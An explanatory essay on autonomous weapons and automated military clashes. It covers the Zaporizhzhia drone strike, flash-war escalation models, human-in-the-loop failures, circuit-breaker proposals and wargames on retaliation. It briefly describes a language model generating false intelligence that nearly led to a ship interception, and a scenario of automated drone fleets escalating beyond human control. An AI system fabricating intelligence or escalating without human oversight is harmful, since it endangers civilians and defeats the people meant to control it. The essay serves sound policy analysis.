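# How an automated military clash would affect civilians: escalation, politics and psychology

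## What an automated clash is, and what has happened so far

An automated clash is an exchange of force in which machines on at least one side select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. A commander may plan it that way, or it may happen by accident. Armed forces have automated parts of their work for decades, but a person has nearly always chosen whom or what to attack. The war between Russia and Ukraine has begun to change this, because both armies jam the radio signals that pilots use to control drones, and a drone that finds its own target doesn't need those signals. Most of the evidence on automated attacks that kill people comes from this war, but there is little of it, and it comes largely from Ukrainian officials and companies, who have their own reasons for sharing it.

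### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia's V2U drone is an example. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as a small aircraft with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, a camera and a commercial computer board. A neural network on the board detects vehicles, infrastructure and human activity in the camera's images. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication, so no operator could have been involved after launch. A cruise missile that flies itself to coordinates entered by an officer is not autonomous in this sense, because the officer chose the target.

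A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. IRRA, a program from the Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero, processes video aboard a reconnaissance drone, marks objects of interest and sends the ground station an alert with their location. ZALA describes it as a civilian product for monitoring energy sites and spotting fires, but CSIS infers that it also runs in the company's military drones.

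Writers on these weapons classify them by how much control a person has over each attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. ZALA's strike drone, the Lancet, mostly works this way. A reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, and a crew on the ground selects one and sends its coordinates to the Lancet. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person vetoes it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in its automatic mode, fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after launch, as with the V2U that has no modem.

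The degree of human control over a weapon can change in mid-flight. On the ordinary version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, the operator locks on to a target and software steers the last stretch. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone carries on and the operator can no longer call off the attack.

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) also defines two of the several forms escalation can take. In accidental escalation, an event nobody intended makes a conflict grow. In early August 2026 a drone exploded in Bulgaria, which is not a party to the war. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026), Bulgaria's defence minister saw no reason to think the explosion was intentional, and Ukraine's foreign ministry denied having targeted the country. If Bulgaria or its allies had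 responded with force, that would have been accidental escalation.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act crosses a line that the actor did not know the other side had drawn. Sacks notes that Chinese military scholars have written about limited strikes as a way to deter an opponent. If Beijing launched such a strike as a warning, Washington might take it for the start of a war.

In deliberate escalation, one side intentionally raises the level of violence. bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* (2026) treats the Russian attacks on petrol stations as deliberate escalation, in retaliation in kind for Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries.

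A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. Sacks argues that unreliable autonomous weapons endanger this stability because the side with more of them gains a growing advantage from striking first.

### Three different events

People often use "AI weapons going wrong" to describe three kinds of event that have little in common beyond the hardware. A weapon may malfunction or misidentify a target and kill civilians. An automated attack may go roughly as its owners intended, and people on the other side then decide how to respond. Or two automated forces may fight each other without any person making decisions between moves.

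The difference affects what governments can do afterwards. A government whose weapon has malfunctioned can admit it, apologise and pay compensation, and the other government has to decide whether to believe it. After an intended attack, the attacker cannot offer that explanation, but both governments usually still have time to think. A clash between two automated forces may remove that time as well, since each system's reaction can set off the other's.

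Real incidents do not always fit under one description. The best-documented one so far was a malfunction in the middle of an intended attack.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya flying in a group of about six drones headed towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. The drone failed to get past an apartment building near the station, hit a wall and exploded close to people who had taken shelter. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

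The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August, and later accounts rely mainly on it. Ukrainian air-defence commanders and forensic specialists told the newspaper that nobody was flying the drone. Russian operators had sent it towards the petrol station, where onboard software was to choose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

The evidence for this varies in strength. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of them was transmitting. That alone is weak evidence, as DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out, because a drone with a decades-old kind of autopilot can also fly silently to stored coordinates. But such a drone would not need the Jetson Orin that investigators also found. This minicomputer, made by the American chip company Nvidia, costs a few hundred dollars and is usually used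 in robots and computer-vision systems. Nvidia identified the part from photographs, according to The Insider. Nvidia denied selling it in Russia and said it could not trace every unit that passes through resellers.

The strongest evidence is the software, since a chip shows only what a drone could have done. The Russians had not encrypted the module, so investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which kinds of object to attack. By this account, the software could do much more than that of the ordinary Molniya, which CSIS says follows a contrasting shape the operator has already picked, without recognising what the shape is.

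Some of this is hard to verify independently. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped Molniyas, but that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Officials say that its module was also readable. Ukraine, which is a party to the war, did the forensic work. The drone never reached the station, so the claim that it was targeting the propane tanks is partly inferred from what its software could recognise. None of this makes the account unlikely, and inventing the readable code would take elaborate work. But the case for autonomy is stronger for this type of drone than for the particular drone that killed the three people.

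People could also disagree about how much the machine decided. Its operators chose the city and the petrol station, and left the software to find an object there. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon because it made the final selection on board, but it did so within narrow limits set by people who had directed it at a civilian site. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion piece published days before governments met in Geneva to discuss a treaty on such weapons, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators had selected a category of target and no particular victim.

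They had also aimed many others at such sites. In *Russia's new target*, Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues (2026) reported that Russia hit more than 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June and July. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes on the city's stations in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people and injured 29. She called the strikes deliberate terrorism.

The deaths of 6 July came from a navigation failure, but nobody in Ukraine had reason to see them as an innocent mistake, because a drone that worked perfectly would have exploded among propane tanks at a petrol station. The two countries were also already at war, so no leader had to decide whether to start one over three deaths. The strike is good evidence that such weapons kill civilians, but it reveals little about how a government at peace would react to a real accident.

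The strike, which killed three people, seems to have been part of a series of trials. Russia had been flying AI-guided Molniyas since May. City air-defence officials told the Times that the tests concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and said they did not know why. Their commander, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, thinks the Russians are trying to find and fix the system's mistakes.

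### The test near Bakhmut

The other reported case of autonomous drones killing people is from Ukraine, and the evidence for it is thinner. It became public on 10 June 2026 through New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

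The test took place around mid-2024, near Bakhmut and the neighbouring town of Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what their makers called "Terminator mode". They cut their communications, so nobody could watch as they searched an area and attacked what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Human pilots later inspected the area with other drones, and the Ukrainians concluded that the ten had destroyed a truck and killed "a couple of soldiers".

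That conclusion is based on footage the piloted drones took afterwards of a place where soldiers had died, but many other weapons were also killing soldiers on that heavily contested part of the front. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) makes the general point that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation of the law harder to prove and easier to deny. The lack of records also makes it harder to prove that an attack succeeded.

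Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to. Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible, but it rests on his word alone. Ukraine officially forbids the use of AI for the final stage of an attack on people, and it would be odd for him to make up, at an embassy event, something his government says it does not do. But he also makes drones for a living, and a weapon that kills everything in front of it would appeal to some buyers.

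If the account is true, the Bakhmut quadcopters had a much looser task than the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia. The Molniya's software looked for objects on a list at a given site, whereas the quadcopters had permission to attack anything in an area. Civilians' safety depended on the operators choosing a stretch of front line where they expected to find only soldiers.

### Earlier claims

Neither case is certain to be the first of its kind. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a data connection to an operator. Its report left it unclear whether those drones had killed anyone, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021).

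CSIS describes a more troubling incident from May 2025, in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS also says Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Yet Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Times that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Both statements can be true if people were injured rather than killed in the earlier cases, or if the earlier evidence was weaker.

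It may have been weaker. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025, just after the May attack, still contained mobile-network modems. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that an operator could use the mobile connection to fly the drone and attack a target manually. A person may therefore have contributed to what looked like a decision by the group.

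### Machine against machine

There appears to be no public account of an engagement between two automated forces that harmed civilians, either before the Zaporizhzhia strike or since. In the nearest case, over the same city in the same month, only one side was automated. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews with interceptor drones shot down an AI-guided Molniya, the first confirmed success against that version.

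An automated clash needs automatic defence as well as automatic attack, and the defence is still missing. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (November 2025), Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that a fully autonomous interceptor did not yet exist, though some devices had parts of the technology. One Ukrainian developer expected there could be thousands by the end of 2026. More recently, Small Wars Journal described plans for a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only at the last step.

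Automated attack is further along on both sides. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months. A loitering munition is a drone that can wait in the air for a target and then dive into it. The Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this does not prove that crews let it do so without approval. Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

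No one has reported machines fighting machines, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Two drones without data links could destroy each other, and neither army would have a recording. If the debris fell on a house, investigators would have to work out what had happened from the fragments.

If such a clash happened, its effects would follow in a rough order. The machines might escalate before anyone could step in. Leaders would then have to decide whether to retaliate, perhaps on the advice of other AI systems. Meanwhile, they and the public would look for someone to blame, and the public would make its own demands. People within reach of the weapons would live with the attacks and the expectation of more, and fear and false reports would spread far beyond the drones' range. Later, governments might change the rules.

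## How automated forces can escalate faster than people can intervene

A flash war is fighting that escalates faster than people can stop it because automated systems react to one another. There is no public record of one. The idea is about ten years old and comes from the stock market, where trading programs had already pushed prices down faster than anyone could follow.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, drew the comparison in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His main worry was a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. But he also noted that opponents hide their software from each other, so neither can know how the two programs will interact, and that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He used the term "flash war"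 in *Foreign Policy* (2018) and repeated the warning in a later interview with 80,000 Hours.

Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich, made an early version of a similar argument in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016). He and the physicist Jürgen Altmann developed it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagine a severe crisis in which two countries have stationed swarms of armed drones close to each other. A side that waits may lose its swarm, so the software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by dodging or firing back. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start an exchange of fire. Neither side could rehearse this without the other side's software. Altmann and Sauer do not expect the same escalation where only one side has such weapons.

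### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Both arguments rely on the events of the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had lost more than 9% of its value, much of it within minutes. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists their preliminary findings from that May and their full account from 30 September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the full account at length and adds an analysis of trading records from the market where the trouble began.

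At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract, in effect a bet on the level of the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

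At first there were plenty of buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. Others bought futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. But high-frequency traders do not hold what they buy for long. Their programs were soon passing contracts back and forth, and each trade added to the volume that the fund's program was tracking, which made that program sell faster. Nobody had designed this loop, which arose because the output of one set of programs was the input of another.

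By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, said that the sale of 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down by 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second.

At 2:45:28, Stop Logic, a safeguard in the exchange's software, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price beyond a set range. During the halt, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set a new opening price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

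The five-second halt worked in the market it covered, but trading in individual shares was still disrupted. According to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, firms that normally stand ready to buy had paused their systems or withdrawn, fearing a wider problem, so sell orders went through at whatever price remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

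People still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior CFTC official held him partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by a US Army officer and two academics, calls high-frequency traders' programs the primary drivers. That goes too far, because Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed. On 6 May, as on the three days before, they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell.

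That finding is more worrying for weapons than a malfunction would have been, because an engineer who tested each program on 5 May would have found nothing wrong with it.

### When a loop grows and when it dies out

Suppose that side A's software answers each attack with *a* attacks of its own, and side B's software answers each attack with *b*. One attack by B then leads to *a* attacks from A, which lead to *a* × *b* attacks from B. Each full round multiplies the number of attacks by *ab*, so after *n* rounds it has been multiplied by (*ab*)ⁿ. The fighting grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

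With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.2, the fighting becomes 1.8 times as heavy each round, though neither number looks reckless on its own. After ten rounds, which take 50 seconds at five seconds each, the fighting is about 357 times as heavy as at the start. If an officer needed one minute to work out what was going on, it would by then be more than 1,100 times as heavy as at the start.

If B's software instead answers with only 0.6 attacks for each one it receives, and A's stays as it was, each round multiplies the fighting by 0.9, so the exchange shrinks and ends without anyone stepping in. B's first attack still leads to about 25 attacks in all, 10 by B and 15 by A, which could kill many people if they fell on a city.

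B alone made the difference here. With A at 1.5, the exchange dies down only if *b* is below two-thirds. At 0.8 it still escalates, even though B fires back less than it receives, because 1.5 × 0.8 is 1.2, which is greater than 1. A government therefore cannot tell from its own settings alone whether its software is safe. It would also need to know the other side's settings, which are secret.

Altmann and Sauer recall a similar escalation between two booksellers on Amazon. The sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until, in April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who followed the prices, worked out that one program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at 1.27 times the first. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%. This went on for weeks before one of the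 sellers noticed.

The mathematics is older than computers. Between the world wars the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the armaments of two countries. The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, *α* and *β* measure how much cost and weariness hold it back, and *g* and *h* represent its standing grievances. The race runs out of control when *kl* > *αβ*, which is the same as *ab* > 1 if *a* = *k*/*α* and *b* = *l*/*β*. Richardson was describing budgets that people set over years. He said the equations showed what people would do if they did not stop to think. Software with a fixed rule for firing back applies that rule without reconsidering it, unless its designers have built in a pause.

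The simple model treats all attacks as equal, although interceptors, which destroy only incoming drones, do not provoke further attacks in the same way. It also ignores the launchers each side loses, and assumes that both sides detect every attack and have unlimited ammunition. If each side had 500 weapons, both would run out during the tenth round, so limited ammunition would stop the fighting, but only after nearly every weapon had been fired. Above all, the values 1.5 and 1.2 are invented. No public measurements of *a* or *b* appear to exist for any real weapon, so the model can illustrate how a flash war would work but cannot be used to estimate how likely one is.

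### How the first shot could happen

A wrong identification would be enough to set off the loop. Sensors can mistake one thing for another, and software may do so in ways that no person would. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition programs identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. People could not guess which images would fool the software, so they could not have kept those images away from it. Programs have improved a great deal since then.

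Ordinary programming errors are another possible cause. By the estimates Scharre quotes, even rigorously tested software has 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at the lower rate means about 2,000 errors. Most will never matter, but some can be serious. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight aircraft lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, which nobody had thought to test. They failed together because they ran the same software. Identical drones would also share faults, so several of them might register the same nonexistent attack.

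People may also mistake such a fault for human error. In 2017 the USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The US Navy initially blamed the crew (Ding, 2024), but later investigators pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. A commander who makes that mistake during a clash may discipline or replace an operator while the faulty software keeps running.

An enemy can deliberately trigger the first shot by sending false signals, breaking into the software, or learning how it reacts and provoking the reaction he wants. Prosecutors said the London trader used the last method on other firms' programs. A third country or an armed group could use any of these methods to set two rivals against each other.

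The software may also fire first because its owners set it to. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments program "red lines" into their drone fleets, and leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. The automatic counterattacks are excessive, so each one crosses another of the opponent's red lines. Leaders who would like to stop are afraid of looking weak at home, and in the end almost everyone dies. The scenario proves nothing, but its early steps are ordinary politics, and they suggest why someone might choose values of *a* and *b* above 1. If the other side did not know where a red line was, crossing it would be inadvertent escalation, even though every machine had worked as ordered.

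### What human checking can and cannot do

The usual answer to this is to keep a person in the loop. Two cases from before AI weapons give some idea of how much that helps.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 24 March, one battery's software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have corrected the error, but it worked badly, as it had in many exercises. The battery could not fire without a person's approval, but the operator accepted the software's classification and approved the attack, which killed the Tornado's crew. Army investigators later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias.

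After that, crews kept their Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April one battery picked up what looked like a ballistic missile, probably because of interference from other radars. Because of the standby precaution, the operator had to switch the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in automatic mode, where "ready" amounted to an order to fire, and the operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The battery fired at a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, killing the pilot. Investigators never fully established why it hit the aircraft.

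The two shootdowns were among only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, though allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. An incident between the two shootdowns looks more like the start of an exchange of fire. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, who had reason to be nervous after the first shootdown, fired at the radar and destroyed it. No one died and the incident went no further, but it might have escalated if other batteries had been set to return fire automatically.

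Scharre reads these cases as showing that people kept the mistakes from being repeated, though they failed to prevent them in the first place. Crews could see that something had gone wrong and could reach the equipment. Defense One (2015) makes the same point about physical access, and adds that a software "kill switch" for a distant weapon works only while the communications link is up.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a new warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. His orders were to report an attack to his superiors. Petrov thought a country starting a nuclear war was unlikely to send only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right, because Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

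No one knows what the leadership would have done if Petrov had reported the alarm as real. He could not launch missiles himself, and officers above him might also have had doubts. Even so, Defense One (2015) understandably uses his case to argue that a person in the loop acts as a "human circuit breaker".

Petrov had some minutes to judge the alarm, because a missile from another continent takes up to half an hour to arrive. He could also compare the alarm with his own idea of what a real attack would look like, which did not depend on the warning system. The Patriot operator in March 2003 had very little time and no such reason for doubt, because the target looked like the sort of missile that would be coming for his radar. If automated forces exchange fire every few seconds, the people watching will be in the Patriot operator's position.

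People trying to intervene would also have to understand what they were seeing. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, several automatic safety systems started within 13 seconds, and the operators acted quickly too. But even with no enemy trying to mislead them, the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, and some of what they did in the meantime made things worse.

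### Where the comparison with the market breaks down

Weapons are much slower than trades. At 120 kilometres an hour, a drone needs seven minutes to cover the 14 kilometres from the front line to Zaporizhzhia. If both sides answered only after being hit, one round would take 14 minutes and ten rounds well over two hours, which would give people time to intervene by telephone. The five-second rounds in the example would need either forces that are very close together, like the swarms Altmann and Sauer describe, or software that answers a launch without waiting for the impact. In the second case, hundreds of drones might be in the air before the first one landed, and nobody could call back those that had no radio.

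Weapons also run out of ammunition, while two trading programs can pass the same contract back and forth all day. Scharre counts ammunition as one factor in a weapon's damage potential, meaning the harm it can do before someone corrects it. The other factors are how dangerous the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes. A drone that carries one warhead and destroys itself has a small damage potential, but several thousand drones with the same fault have a large one.

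Other differences make war more dangerous than trading. Most prices recovered within half an hour, and exchanges cancelled many of the strangest trades, but deaths in war are irreversible. Traders compete under common rules, whereas armies try to deceive and destroy each other. Markets also get constant practice. Scharre reports that automatic halts stopped trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Armies have no such record of small failures to learn from. There is also no authority above two countries at war that could halt both.

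CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* casts doubt on the idea of flash wars, arguing that claims about them rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games, and had not been tested. It also argues that better information can calm a crisis, and that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm. In the researchers' 2023 wargames, a rival's AI had no observable effect on players' strategy, but the games tested how people plan, not how machines react to each other.

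They are right about the evidence. Their point about leaders is weaker, because a flash war would not need leaders to hand over every decision. It would be enough for commanders on both sides to let their defences fire back without human approval. Navies already do this against missiles because a person would react too slowly.

### Automatic pauses in weapons

If people are too slow to stop the escalation, software might be able to. Some of the technology exists in a limited form. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians or the markings of humanitarian sites. These systems protect only people whom the attacker does not want to hit, so they would not have helped in Zaporizhzhia, where the operators had chosen a petrol station as their target.

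A pause that could stop a flash war would have to cover both sides. The officer and academics at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law propose one modeled on the pauses used by stock exchanges. Governments would first agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would then require every military AI system to have a circuit breaker tied to that measure. If the fighting grew too fast, all the breakers would trip and temporarily suspend or reduce offensive action. Reconnaissance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening while they decided what to do.

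The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that an aggressor could take what he wants in steps too small to trip the breaker. He could also trip it deliberately with a burst of cheap drone attacks, freezing the defender's automated weapons, and then advance with ordinary soldiers, to whom the pause does not apply. The paper suggests a measure that also captures subtler aggression, and a right for defenders to respond proportionately during the pause. It accepts that a defender might lose some ground, but considers this better than a wider war.

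A right to respond proportionately would not end the fighting, though. If each side may answer one attack with one attack, *a* and *b* are both 1, and so is their product. The exchange then continues at the same level until one side runs out of weapons or someone stops it. For it to die out, at least one side has to answer with less than it receives.

A pause would also be difficult in practice, because a drone built to work without a radio link cannot receive the order and cannot detect on its own how many fronts the war has. Its designers could only give it a cruder limit, such as a time after which it stops attacking. The futures exchange was able to pause trading in 2010 because every E-mini trade passed through its own computers.

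A government could also limit its own automated defences without waiting for a treaty, for example by letting them fire back a fixed number of times before a person has to approve any more. By the logic of the model, this would end an exchange if the other side's software is only reacting. But if the other side is attacking on purpose, it can keep firing without return fire while the defences wait for approval. In the first minute a commander cannot reliably tell which he is facing, and he is likely to have set the limit with a deliberate attack in mind.

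## Whether leaders retaliate: theory and wargames

Political leaders face the same uncertainty as that commander, though they usually have hours or days to think. After an automated attack kills people, they have to guess whether the other government meant it and whether more attacks are coming. Game theory shows how leaders who both want peace can still attack each other out of fear. But experiments suggest that military officers react mildly to an attack that destroys only a machine.

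### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling, who was mainly concerned with nuclear forces, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

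A small game with invented numbers shows how it works. Countries A and B each choose between waiting and striking, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the results for A, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −100 |
| A strikes | −20 | −60 |

Peace is the best result for both, since A spends money, loses lives and draws condemnation even if its attack goes unanswered. The worst result for A is to wait while B strikes, because A then loses much of its ability to defend itself.

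Let *p* be the probability, as A's leader sees it, that B will strike. Waiting gives A an average payoff of −100*p*, and striking gives −20(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = −20 − 40*p*. Striking is therefore better when *p* is above one third. At *p* = 0.4, waiting gives −40 and striking gives −36, so A's leader does better by attacking, even though he thinks B will probably hold back and he has nothing to gain from a war.

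An automated incident can push *p* over that threshold. Suppose A's leader starts with *p* at 10%, and then one of B's drones destroys a radar station. The chance of such an incident might be 60% if B were preparing an attack, because radars are an obvious first target, and 5% if B were not, because a drone could malfunction. In 1,000 such crises, B would be preparing an attack in 100, and 60 of those would include the incident. In the other 900, there would be 45 malfunctions. So 60 of the 105 incidents would be the start of an attack, and the leader's estimate should rise from 10% to 57%.

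B's leader may know that his drone malfunctioned, but he can make the same calculation and see that A now has a reason to strike. That raises his estimate of the chance that A will attack. If the estimate passes one third, he has a reason to strike first, which would start a war over something he knows was an accident.

A's best choice depends heavily on how often the machines fail. If the chance of a malfunction were 20% instead of 5%, the same incident would raise *p* to only 25%, and A should wait. A weapon known to have accidents would cause less alarm each time it failed, though it would also fail more often. Armies have good reasons to keep accident records secret, so the other side has to guess how often the weapons fail.

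Waiting is safer for a country whose forces can survive a first strike. If A loses 70 instead of 100 when it waits and B strikes, the threshold rises from one third to two thirds, so A should wait at 57%. For a loss of *L*, the threshold is 20/(*L* − 40), as long as *L* is above 60. B benefits too, because it has less reason to fear an attack from A.

Automated weapons could move this threshold either way. Thousands of cheap drones scattered around a country are hard to destroy all at once. But two swarms close to each other, as in the scenario from Altmann and Sauer, make waiting more dangerous. If that raised *L* to 140, the threshold would fall to one fifth. In an article by Keating (2026), *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that if the United States became so good at using AI that it might quickly win a war over Taiwan,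 China would come under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

The game leaves out most of what leaders do in a crisis, such as raising alert levels, negotiating in secret or hitting something small. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed its pilot. Moscow had not authorised the shootdown, so in that respect it resembled an automated accident. Kennedy did not retaliate, though *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) quotes him as saying that the United States should bomb the missile sites if they fired on more planes. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. At those odds, striking would have been his best choice in the game with the numbers in the table, but in reality he had other options and time to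 try them.

### A false alarm in spring 2026

Leaders can also overestimate a threat when no weapon has fired. During the American war with Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, describing a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military quickly began planning a response. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that forces were preparing to intercept the ship. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

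Biddle's title overstates what happened, because intercepting a ship is not a war and nobody knows how China would have reacted. The account also comes from unnamed sources. Still, in this case AI-generated misinformation brought one nuclear power close to using force against another's ship. Officials had time to find the mistake because ships are slow. A false report of drones heading for an air base might have left them only a few minutes.

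### Restraint when nobody is on board

Lin-Greenberg, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a more hopeful theory, which he calls remote-controlled restraint. He argues that states retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. One reason is that a drone costs less than a crewed aircraft and nobody dies with it, so there is less need to destroy whatever shot it down or to show that such attacks will be punished. Another is that deaths make people angry, and angry people take more risks to get even. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone more easily, since it has no dead or captured pilot to explain.

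He tested this with 28 people who had US military experience. He randomly divided them into seven teams of three to five, and each team played one game. The players acted as planners at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country, has a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia.

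The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed plane, for the other three. All four people aboard the MC-12 died. The scenario was otherwise identical. No opposing team played Katunia, so the games show only how people chose their first response. Note-takers recorded the discussions and interviewed each team afterwards.

None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, and players joked about sending Katunia a bill for the Predator. One team wanted to move later flights further from the border and have diplomats condemn the shootdown. Another planned to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions and send fighter escorts with the next drones. The other two preferred a diplomatic protest with a higher state of alert, and a show of force near the disputed area. Only one team considered a military operation to recover or destroy the wreckage, but only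 "if easy".

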